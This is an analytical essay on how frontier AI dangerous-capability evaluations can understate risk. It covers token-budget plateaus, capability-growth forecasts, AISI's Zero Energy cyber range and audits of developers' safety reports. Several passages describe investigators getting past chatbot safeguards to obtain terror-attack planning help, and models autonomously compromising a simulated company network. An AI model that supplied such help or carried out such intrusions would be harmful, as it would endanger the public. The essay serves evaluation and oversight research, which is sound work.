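Evaluators can check whether a token budget is large enough by seeing whether the success curve has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the cap, then divide the difference by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. This gives the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if each doubling kept adding the same amount to the score. They treat a curve as nearly flat if this gain is below one percentage point.

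If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 41.5% with 50 million, its score is rising by about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (1.5/0.30, where 0.30 is log10 of 2), so the evaluator should extend the budget. If the second score is 40.2%, the gain is only about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, and more tokens probably won't help much with the same scaffold.

Chance can easily affect this check. In 355 runs (71 tasks with five runs each), one late success adds 0.28 points to the score, which gives a slope of about 0.9, just below the limit. A second raises the slope to about 1.9. Evaluators need more runs before they can confidently call such a curve flat.

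Evaluators also have to look at where performance levels off as the token budget grows. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, whereas the newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it, so even versions of the same model may need separate checks.

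Requiring a flat curve is more useful than requiring a fixed number of tokens because laboratories count tokens differently. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), for example, includes cached input, which is text that the model has already processed and reads again. A requirement of 50 million tokens would therefore demand different amounts of work from different laboratories. The paper explains that leaving out cached input would move the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape, so a flat curve would still be flat.

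A flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help with one scaffold and one way of using the model. Evaluators should repeat the test with a second scaffold, allow several attempts, and see whether brief fine-tuning raises the score. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", based on whether more computing still lets the model solve harder tasks. It also wants to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. Evaluators could test these predictions by publishing a forecast from the first 5 million tokens and then continuing the run to 50 million.

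Readers can't make any of these checks without the settings. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported scores on the general benchmarks in their study, and 42 didn't state a token budget. Developers could publish the whole curve with the scaffold, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Outside teams with a realistic attacker's budget could then try to beat the score at which the curve flattens. If they rarely did much better, the plateau would be good evidence that the settings were sufficient for that model and type of task. If they often did, evaluators would need to put more work into scaffolds and fine-tuning before relying on a plateau.

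## Whether capability-growth scenarios have been too low

A flat curve describes one model with the tools available on the day of the test. A developer relies on the result until the next test, while attackers write better scaffolds and the developer trains better versions. This happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026. AISI had tested one version before release and then received a newer one. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

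Evaluators need a capability-growth scenario to judge how long a result will hold. They often state it as a doubling time, the number of months it takes for the time horizon to double.

### One result under three growth rates

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 4 hours today, the developer considers 8 hours dangerous, and the next test is six months away. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon after t months is 4 × 2^(t/d) hours.

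| Doubling time | Horizon after six months | Time until it reaches 8 hours | Highest result today that stays below 8 hours for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.7 hours | 8 months | 4.8 hours |
| 4 months | 11.3 hours | 4 months | 2.8 hours |
| 3 months | 16 hours | 3 months | 2 hours |

The developer can wait for the next test if the doubling time is eight months, but it needs safeguards before then under either of the shorter doubling times. The decision changes at a doubling time of six months, even though the model and its score are the same in every row.

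Testing every three months would make the decision less sensitive to the growth rate. At the next test, the horizon would be 6.7 hours if the doubling time were four months, and would just have reached 8 hours if it were three.

An error in the starting value can matter as much as an error in the growth rate. Suppose the evaluator's poor scaffold made the measured horizon too low, and the true horizon today is 5 hours. Even with an eight-month doubling time, it would reach 8.4 hours by the next test. A low token budget can cause both errors, because it can lower the measured horizon and make progress look slower.

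### A model of late warnings

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how testing can fail to keep up with growth in dangerous capabilities. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, and the true danger of AI systems rises over time. Each test can show that a system has reached a certain level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so it is a lower bound on the true danger.

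Tests also differ in sensitivity, k, the rate at which they detect danger around a given level. If k is the same at every level, then by the time a system's true level reaches y, the chance that the tests have detected it crossing the threshold y* is 1 − e^(−k(y − y*)). With a threshold of 5 and a true level of 7, that chance is 98% for sensitive tests (k = 2) and 63% for weak tests (k = 0.5).

Testing can fail in this model because the estimate is biased or because the warning is late. The estimate is below the true level by about 1/k on average, which is half a level with the sensitive tests and two levels with the weak ones. When the warning comes, it is on average 0.5 levels past the threshold with the sensitive tests and 1.5 levels past it with the weak ones.

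Both problems get worse if evaluators have too few hard tests. Bova and colleagues lower k to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to build tests for greater dangers. The sensitive tests then miss the crossing altogether about 10% of the time, and the weak ones about 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

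Building only very hard tests doesn't solve the problem either. Evaluators would badly underestimate the danger until systems reached the tested levels, and would then have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

The growth rate determines how many months late a warning comes. If danger rises by one level every six months, a lag of 1.5 levels is nine months. If it rises twice as fast, the same lag is four and a half months, but the system is just as far past the threshold when evaluators notice. Faster growth also gives evaluators less time to build harder tests, which lowers k at the levels where they most need it to be high.

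Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the model can't be used to estimate how late real warnings are. It also puts all dangers on one scale and assumes that tests never give false alarms. But it shows that evaluators should use a growth scenario to decide which tests to build, as well as how much margin to add to a score. Even an early alarm may not help, because a company working to a deadline may dismiss it as false and then look for tests that support the dismissal.

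### The duty to forecast in the EU Code

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have to make their own assumption about capability growth. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. Developers define these levels of risk themselves, for example by what a model can do.

If the developer in the example above starts its next tier at 8 hours, its estimate could be three months or eight months, depending on the doubling time. Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single date. A developer that expects slow growth can still report a distant date and prepare accordingly, but the estimate at least gives officials a claim they can later compare with what happened.

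The signatories discussed this duty in March 2026. A month earlier, AISI had concluded internally that cyber capabilities were growing much faster than it had thought in November. A signatory that had based its estimate on the November figure would already have needed to revise it.

### How AISI's cyber estimates changed

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. Task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second, so a plan based on the November estimate would have allowed for less than half the growth implied by the February one.

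Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or part of a new, faster trend.

Before those two models appeared, AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That was a sensible check on past data, but it couldn't allow for a change in the growth rate. A developer that had used 5.0 months as its slow case and 4.1 as its fast case would have had much too narrow a range.

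AISI also had too few hard tasks to measure how far the new models had exceeded the trend. Even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. This resembles the case in which Bova and colleagues' tests become less sensitive at higher levels. AISI could tell that the models had exceeded the trend, but the upper limits of its estimates were very uncertain.

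The human times behind the estimates are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. If experts overestimated how long the hard tasks take, recent progress would look faster than it was.

METR's separate measurements of software tasks support the February figure. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, and including Mythos Preview shortened it only to 4 months. Software progress was about as fast as AISI's revised cyber trend, but Mythos Preview did not stand out from the software trend as it did from the cyber one.

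AISI kept raising its cyber forecasts during 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report on the institute's findings. Forecasters who use their evidence well should revise downwards about as often as upwards. One upward revision may be bad luck, but a year of them suggests that the forecasts were biased, or at least that AISI adjusted too slowly.

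### Zero Energy

AISI's clearest failed forecast was about a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

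The range imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a route that AISI had planted for the attacker, but this one didn't. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and computers, one each for general business, administrators and researchers. Defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on individual machines. The models started without a login on the Windows network. They had to recover a password hash, a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can use to gain control, for the main administrator account in the research section.

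GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the method used earlier to calculate an upper limit for ten failures. The prediction still clearly failed, and it would have failed even without the newer model, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September.

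### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range also had no human security team to notice and respond to an attack. The network was small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services. It had no real users, and its software lacked the latest updates. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation.

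These limits matter a great deal when estimating the danger to real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But most of the limits do little to excuse the forecast, because AISI designed the range and presumably knew that it would have no human defenders when it predicted how long the range would last.

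A configuration error is a better excuse for AISI's prediction being wrong. AISI had intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but a router fault let them reach protected internal services directly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI compares this with starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The models therefore solved an easier range than AISI meant to build, and the prediction might have held for the intended version.

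The error probably doesn't explain the whole result. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty router, the range was still too hard for it, so the Astra models must have improved a great deal. AISI also saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. In the next version, AISI plans to test models that start outside the network separately from those that start inside. Repeating the test with the same models would show how much the error helped them.

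A range is also a poor measure of growth, because a model has to complete a long chain of steps to solve it. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish about 1% of attempts, and one that completes each step 99% of the time will finish about 82%. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap. AISI's forecast also relied on a guess about future models and a guess about how hard the range was, and either could have been wrong.

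Irregular used tasks of varying difficulty and found a large but less abrupt improvement between the same two generations. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rates in its FrontierCyber suite rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite, so the suite can still measure improvement in later models.

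All the models in these comparisons come from OpenAI, so the results don't show how fast other companies' models are improving. AISI expects to test models from other companies on its ranges later.

### When attackers get the same abilities

A growth scenario for the most capable models also needs an estimate of when similar abilities will appear in open-weight models. In 2025, AISI mostly found open models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. By mid-2026, it had found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

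If that gap persists, open models could match the September release of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Help Net Security reports that the National Cyber Security Centre expects comparable open models during 2027. AISI is more cautious about extrapolating. Its comparison covered progress up to February 2026, and open models may not match later jumps as quickly. Still, a developer that assumed the old ten-month gap could be preparing for open models to reach that level only in July.

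### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid progress as AI increasingly automates AI research. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, later compared the scenario with events. According to a reader quoting the result on the group's site, actual progress by February 2026 had been about 65% as fast as projected, so a year of projected progress would take about 18 months.

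An error of this size could change the decision in the earlier example. If a developer assumes a four-month doubling time and progress is only 65% as fast, the true doubling time is 6.2 months. A 4-hour horizon then reaches only 7.9 hours by the next test, just short of the danger level, so the developer would have added safeguards earlier than necessary.

Part of the group's error was that it started from too high an estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The group's estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early that year. It says the effect is hard to measure and argues that its forecast may therefore look worse than it was.

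Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, also moved some of their dates for general AI later. Those questions cover a broad set of abilities, and the date may depend on whichever develops slowest. A later date for general AI is therefore compatible with faster progress in hacking.

Progress slower than *AI 2027* projected is also weak evidence that evaluators assume too much growth. The scenario was unusually fast, so progress could fall short of it and still be much faster than a doubling every eight months. The shortfall would count against evaluators' assumptions only if they had used the scenario's growth rate in their own margins.

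The AI Futures Project has since moved some dates earlier again. In an early 2026 update, its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. He had new results for recent models, but he had also switched to METR's revised time-horizon measure, so the change did not come only from faster progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported a slight further move towards earlier dates. Nobody can score these forecasts until the event happens, but the revisions suggest that the slowdown relative to *AI 2027* did not lead to a general shift towards later dates.

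### Cyber, software and biology

The evidence that growth assumptions have been too low is strong only for cybersecurity. AISI repeatedly revised its estimates toward faster growth, and Irregular found large gains on different tasks. Even if the router error explains much of the Zero Energy result, a doubling time of eight months now looks too long for a central estimate, and an adverse case should assume one shorter than 4.7 months.

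For software and AI research, the evidence is mixed. METR's measured time horizons have grown quickly, but *AI 2027* overestimated how soon AI would speed up real programming work. A model can complete longer tasks in tests before its users become much more productive, because they still have to choose the tasks, check the results and fit them together. A developer worried about automated AI research should forecast time horizons and productivity gains separately.

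In the best available comparison from biology, a trial by Hong and colleagues, experts overestimated how much AI would help novices. Far fewer novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks than the experts had predicted. However, this single trial measured the models' usefulness at one time, so it can't show how quickly their capabilities are growing.

Applying the cyber doubling time to every danger would therefore be a mistake, as would using the biology trial to argue for slow growth everywhere. It is also unclear how far developers shared the forecasters' errors. If developers had allowed for a three-month doubling time all along, AISI's low forecasts would not show that the developers' safety margins were too small.

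### Scoring forecasts against results

Evaluators could settle much of the question of whether their growth scenarios have been too low by publishing dated forecasts and scoring them. At each test, they would give a median and an 80% range for the next result, whether for the same model or its successor. They would also state the token budget, scaffold and success rate, and keep these fixed for the comparison so that a larger budget is not mistaken for faster growth. They could report results with better settings separately.

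Forecast errors are easiest to compare in doublings. If an evaluator predicts 6.7 hours and the result is 11.3, the forecast was too low by log₂(11.3/6.7), or about 0.75 doublings. If the result is 4.7 hours, the forecast was too high by about 0.5. Averaging these errors with their signs would show whether forecasts tend to be too low or too high. With ten forecasts whose errors typically vary by about 0.6 doublings, the average would be uncertain by about 0.2, so a persistent shortfall of 0.75 would be hard to attribute to chance. Forecasts for overlapping periods or similar models would provide less evidence, because one surprise could affect them all.

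The forecast ranges also need to be checked against results. About eight in ten results should fall inside an 80% range. If only four in ten do and the other six are above it, the growth scenarios are too low even for planning an adverse case. If results keep falling near or below the bottom of the range, developers are adding safeguards too early.

For ranges such as Zero Energy, evaluators should publish a probability that any model will solve the range by a given date. Before making the forecast, they should run older models on the range and have human experts attempt it, so that they don't mistake an error about its difficulty for unexpected capability growth. Biology would need repeated laboratory trials with the same tasks and similar participants, perhaps once a year.

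Signatories already have to estimate when their models will reach the next tier. The EU's AI Office could start by recording these estimates, comparing them with the actual dates, and publishing the errors without revealing sensitive test details. Developers would also need to disclose the growth rate they used to set each safety margin. If models regularly reached higher tiers before the earliest date their developers had considered plausible, those margins were too small, and the developers should test more often or prepare safeguards sooner.

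## Whether published evaluations leave out adverse cases

AISI's cyber forecasts were too low for most of a year, but AISI doesn't decide what developers test. Developers' published evaluations systematically leave out adverse cases only if their errors tend to make models look safer than they are and come from the choice of cases. A few tests could be missing by chance, or because nobody yet had the tools to run them.

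Upward revisions are weak evidence of a biased choice. Evaluators usually report the best result they have found, and more elicitation can only raise it. Suppose the reasonable ways of testing a model would give scores spread evenly between 30% and 60%, and evaluators pick among them at random. The best score after n tries averages 30 + 30 × n/(n + 1) percent, which is 45% after one try, 50% after two and 55% after five. The published figure would keep rising even though nobody favoured mild settings.

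A more informative approach is to compare the settings an evaluator chose with others it could have used at the time for about the same cost. Without bias, the chosen settings would score below the typical alternative about half the time. If they scored below it much more often, the choice would be biased, whether or not anyone intended it. Existing audits don't make this comparison. Most check documents against a list of what a good report should contain, so these audits can't show whether nobody ran a missing test or a developer ran it and kept it private.

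### How much developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some of their methods. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned". Three models from the second group, Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, have public weights, so attackers can fine-tune them freely. Readers therefore have more reason than usual to ask how hard their developers tried to elicit dangerous capabilities.

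Even the fuller accounts had gaps. OpenAI reported 12 attempts per hacking challenge for GPT-5 and said it had used low-refusal versions, scaffolds and special prompts "where relevant", but didn't specify which tests used which. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests, and Anthropic reported five on a set of written virology questions. None of these numbers is obviously too low, but a reader can't tell whether another choice would have changed the conclusion.

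Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three spring 2025 reports in more detail, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting of each chemical or biological benchmark against STREAM, a 28-item checklist from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). For most benchmarks, two analysts scored the items separately, and all three researchers then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

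Sixteen of the 23 items in the summary were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven appeared in none. Even the best-documented test in the Claude report met only 11 of 23 items at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report fully described its elicitation or specified what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong.

For detecting bias, the most important omission is a statement of what score would show that the developer was wrong. A developer that names this score beforehand has to act on it or explain publicly why it didn't. If no score is named, staff can accept a reassuring result and find reasons to discount an alarming one, and outsiders can't tell whether they have done so.

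The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose companies that disclosed more than most, so other developers' reports were probably less complete. STREAM measures how well developers report their tests, so a weak test could still score well if it was fully described.

### Missing comparisons in biology

The same audit shows how an incomplete report can make a model look less dangerous. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the others. The comparison favors the model on one test, because the experts had answered a harder version. Still, Google's report showed only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones.

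OpenAI's report on o3 obscured the model's improvement over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments when they had to pick a single right answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's version would have seen no improvement. OpenAI can hardly have chosen the easier version to avoid SecureBio's recommendation, though, because SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report.

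A threshold can also be hard to interpret. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's review from 2025, relays criticisms by the research organisation Epoch AI of an Anthropic trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set the danger level at five times the performance of people without the model. The control group scored 25%, which put the danger level at 125%, and no model could have reached that if scores stopped at 100%. The review infers that the scale must have gone higher, but readers had to work that out. They were also given no explanation of the factor of five and no explicit account of how experienced the participants were.

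According to the same review, most biological tests concern novices, and the effect on experts gets much less attention. To judge whether Claude Opus 4 could help experts to a worrying degree, Anthropic used red-teaming (simulated misuse) by a single expert. Trained attackers are therefore plausibly an adverse case that evaluators have neglected.

### What developers commit to in advance

Gaps in a model report may start in the developer's own written safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

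Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified. Their frameworks usually listed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, without a process for finding others. A company that follows such a framework may never test for a danger outside its list. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so it is hard to say which cases a framework requires a company to include.

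Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI and took their ideal framework from an earlier proposal that several of them had helped write. A different ideal would give different scores. But they also calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, so the median company could triple its score by copying commitments other companies had already made.

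These grades cover only promises. A company may test more widely than its framework requires, or promise a test and run it badly. Stelling and colleagues also mainly checked whether a commitment was present, which is easier to judge than its quality.

### The same gap in academic research

Academics also leave out strong models and settings, although they have no model to release. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

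The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. The size is uncertain because most papers didn't include test dates, so the researchers had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Papers also often omitted settings. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether reasoning was turned on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

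This is a much larger sample than any audit of safety reports, and it shows that evaluations can understate what AI can do even when no release depends on the results. It doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, since Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with better models. They also can't say why researchers chose the models they did, though publishing delays and lack of access are both possible reasons. A planned test didn't establish a difference between favourable and unfavourable findings (valence asymmetry).

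Small shortfalls from several settings can add up to a large one. If each of nine settings preserved 95% of a model's ability and the effects were independent, the test would show 63% of it (0.95⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor give this calculation as an illustration and warn that real settings interact. For example, a better scaffold may make up for a missing tool.

One proposal is a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and settings. Another scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), scores how completely published evaluations report such details. It is meant to link eventually to records of outside audits and of what researchers planned beforehand, but those systems don't exist yet. Until they do, it can't show results that nobody published or contributed to its database.

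### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR reviewed the argument with access to material that ordinary auditors don't see, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what was behind the survey's apparently unanimous result.

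The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

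One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no in its report. METR considered this a significant fault in how Anthropic presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold, some of them after a follow-up, and that one hadn't answered.

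Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can make a survey understate a model's capabilities, even if everyone is honest. Suppose five people overrate the model because they misread a question, and five others underrate it for the same reason. Following up only on the high ratings corrects the first group's mistakes but not the second group's. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff. It had no reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard, but noted that staff may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form.

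The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had thought it was 40%, the survey could have looked unanimous and reassuring, although a 40% chance of passing a danger threshold is far from "very low".

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. They first read that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the next safety level in or out, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, because its own trials had shown that developers are bad at estimating how AI affects their work.

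Anthropic's February argument left out an important adverse case. It covered only whether the model could automate research completely, but AI could greatly speed up progress before then. If models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's current policy accounts for this danger by treating a doubling in the rate of AI progress as crossing a threshold.

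METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields. If automation reached biology or cybersecurity first, a low result for AI research would give no warning of it.

Even so, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on other evidence, including its own tests and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report, which it judged inadequate. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%".

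Nearly all these faults made the model look safer, as a systematic bias would. But METR was checking whether a reassuring argument was strong enough, so it was more likely to notice faults in that direction. That review also covered only one argument from one company. In March, METR reached a similar result when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak.

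Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and other private material, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey. METR therefore wrote two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that accounted for the expected corrections. Anthropic could also veto publication. It didn't do so or remove anything, but a review provides less assurance when the company can block it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's next risk report, in August 2026, but hadn't done so.

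### A covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Investigators gave two chatbots a scenario about an attack meant to cause mass casualties and the other two a scenario about economic damage. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. In under 12 hours on each platform, the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained information that could help an attacker, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November.

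GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable after consulting experts and doing its own research. The chatbots' information wasn't new, and some of it was wrong. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match the intended event. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, which makes it harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

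Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't measured uplift because it had no comparison group using ordinary tools, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That criticism is fair. GAO says the chatbots produced plans in hours that would otherwise have taken weeks or months, but it told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed it had run too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't rank the platforms.

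According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026), OpenAI replied that the test had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its safeguards. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses with GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company checked that result. Replayed requests are also an easier test than a new attacker, who can try something else after a refusal.

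The reply is relevant to judging ChatGPT today. But the public was using the earlier version when GAO tested it, so the reply does little to show whether OpenAI had tested that version well enough.

GAO's result shows that safeguards on widely used products failed against fairly ordinary methods, but it is much weaker evidence that developers had left the case out. For GPT-5, OpenAI had commissioned a red-team exercise on planning violent attacks, although *AI and Biological Risk* criticizes the exercise for seeming to test the model's refusals more than its abilities. An attack with conventional weapons might also fall below the level of harm that OpenAI's framework covers.

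### Where developers erred towards caution

Some decisions went against the developer's immediate interest. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53, about half the danger level. Anthropic still concluded that it couldn't rule out the next level of danger, and released the model with stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI similarly restricted Astra before confirming the model's cyber abilities.

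These decisions are good evidence that developers don't always choose the reassuring interpretation. But they don't show that developers tested the right cases, since a developer may act cautiously on every danger it has tested for and still miss others.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. *AI and Biological Risk* notes that in some of Anthropic's computational biology tasks, models relied on what they already knew instead of using tools and working out the answer, which inflated their scores. Forecasts can overstate a model's abilities too, as the experts' forecasts did before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

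Evaluators need to look equally hard for errors in both directions. A developer has more reason to check whether leaked answers raised a high score than to check whether a low score came from a poor scaffold or from faulty files like those national institutes flagged in their joint exercise. If staff investigate only alarming scores, they will remove errors that overstate danger and leave in those that understate it, even if each correction is right.

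Developers sometimes publish their own omissions. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that its filters against biological weapons hadn't covered traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Any safety argument based on the filters covering everyone would have left those people out. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low". The change may reflect new models and new evidence, so it doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was biased.

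### Why cases go missing

Cost is a good explanation for missing laboratory trials, but not for a low token budget in a cyber test, where even long runs are cheap. It is an even weaker explanation for not reporting how many attempts the model had. For an academic with a small grant, access to the best models may be a more serious obstacle than cost.

Time pressure could affect almost any part of an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several internal teams and outside testers working at once. A rushed team tends to reuse an old scaffold and skip the longest tasks. If time were the only problem, developers would run the missing tests after release and publish all the results, including alarming ones. Developers also set their own release dates, so a shortage of time is partly a commercial choice.

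The risk of spreading hazardous information is a strong reason to withhold some details. GAO itself withheld its prompts and its methods for getting past safeguards. A developer may reasonably withhold a question about how to make a weapon, but could still publish the token budget, the number of attempts and the score that would have changed its conclusion. For details that are dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

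Commercial interest would bias errors toward low scores, because a low score can save a developer from delays and expensive safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recall two cases from other industries, in which Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. AI companies have tuned several versions of a model to get a good benchmark score, though they did so to look more capable. McCaslin and colleagues warn that similar practices might reach safety testing, but they don't claim to have found deliberate manipulation there.

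The audits can't separate these explanations, but each one predicts a different pattern. If cost were responsible, the most expensive tests would be missing regardless of the model's score. If secrecy were responsible, the gaps would be mainly in biology and chemistry, and government institutes would have the missing details. If commercial interest were responsible, cases would be missing most often when a model was close to a danger threshold, because one more test could then change the decision. Checking for that last pattern requires knowing which tests developers considered and rejected.

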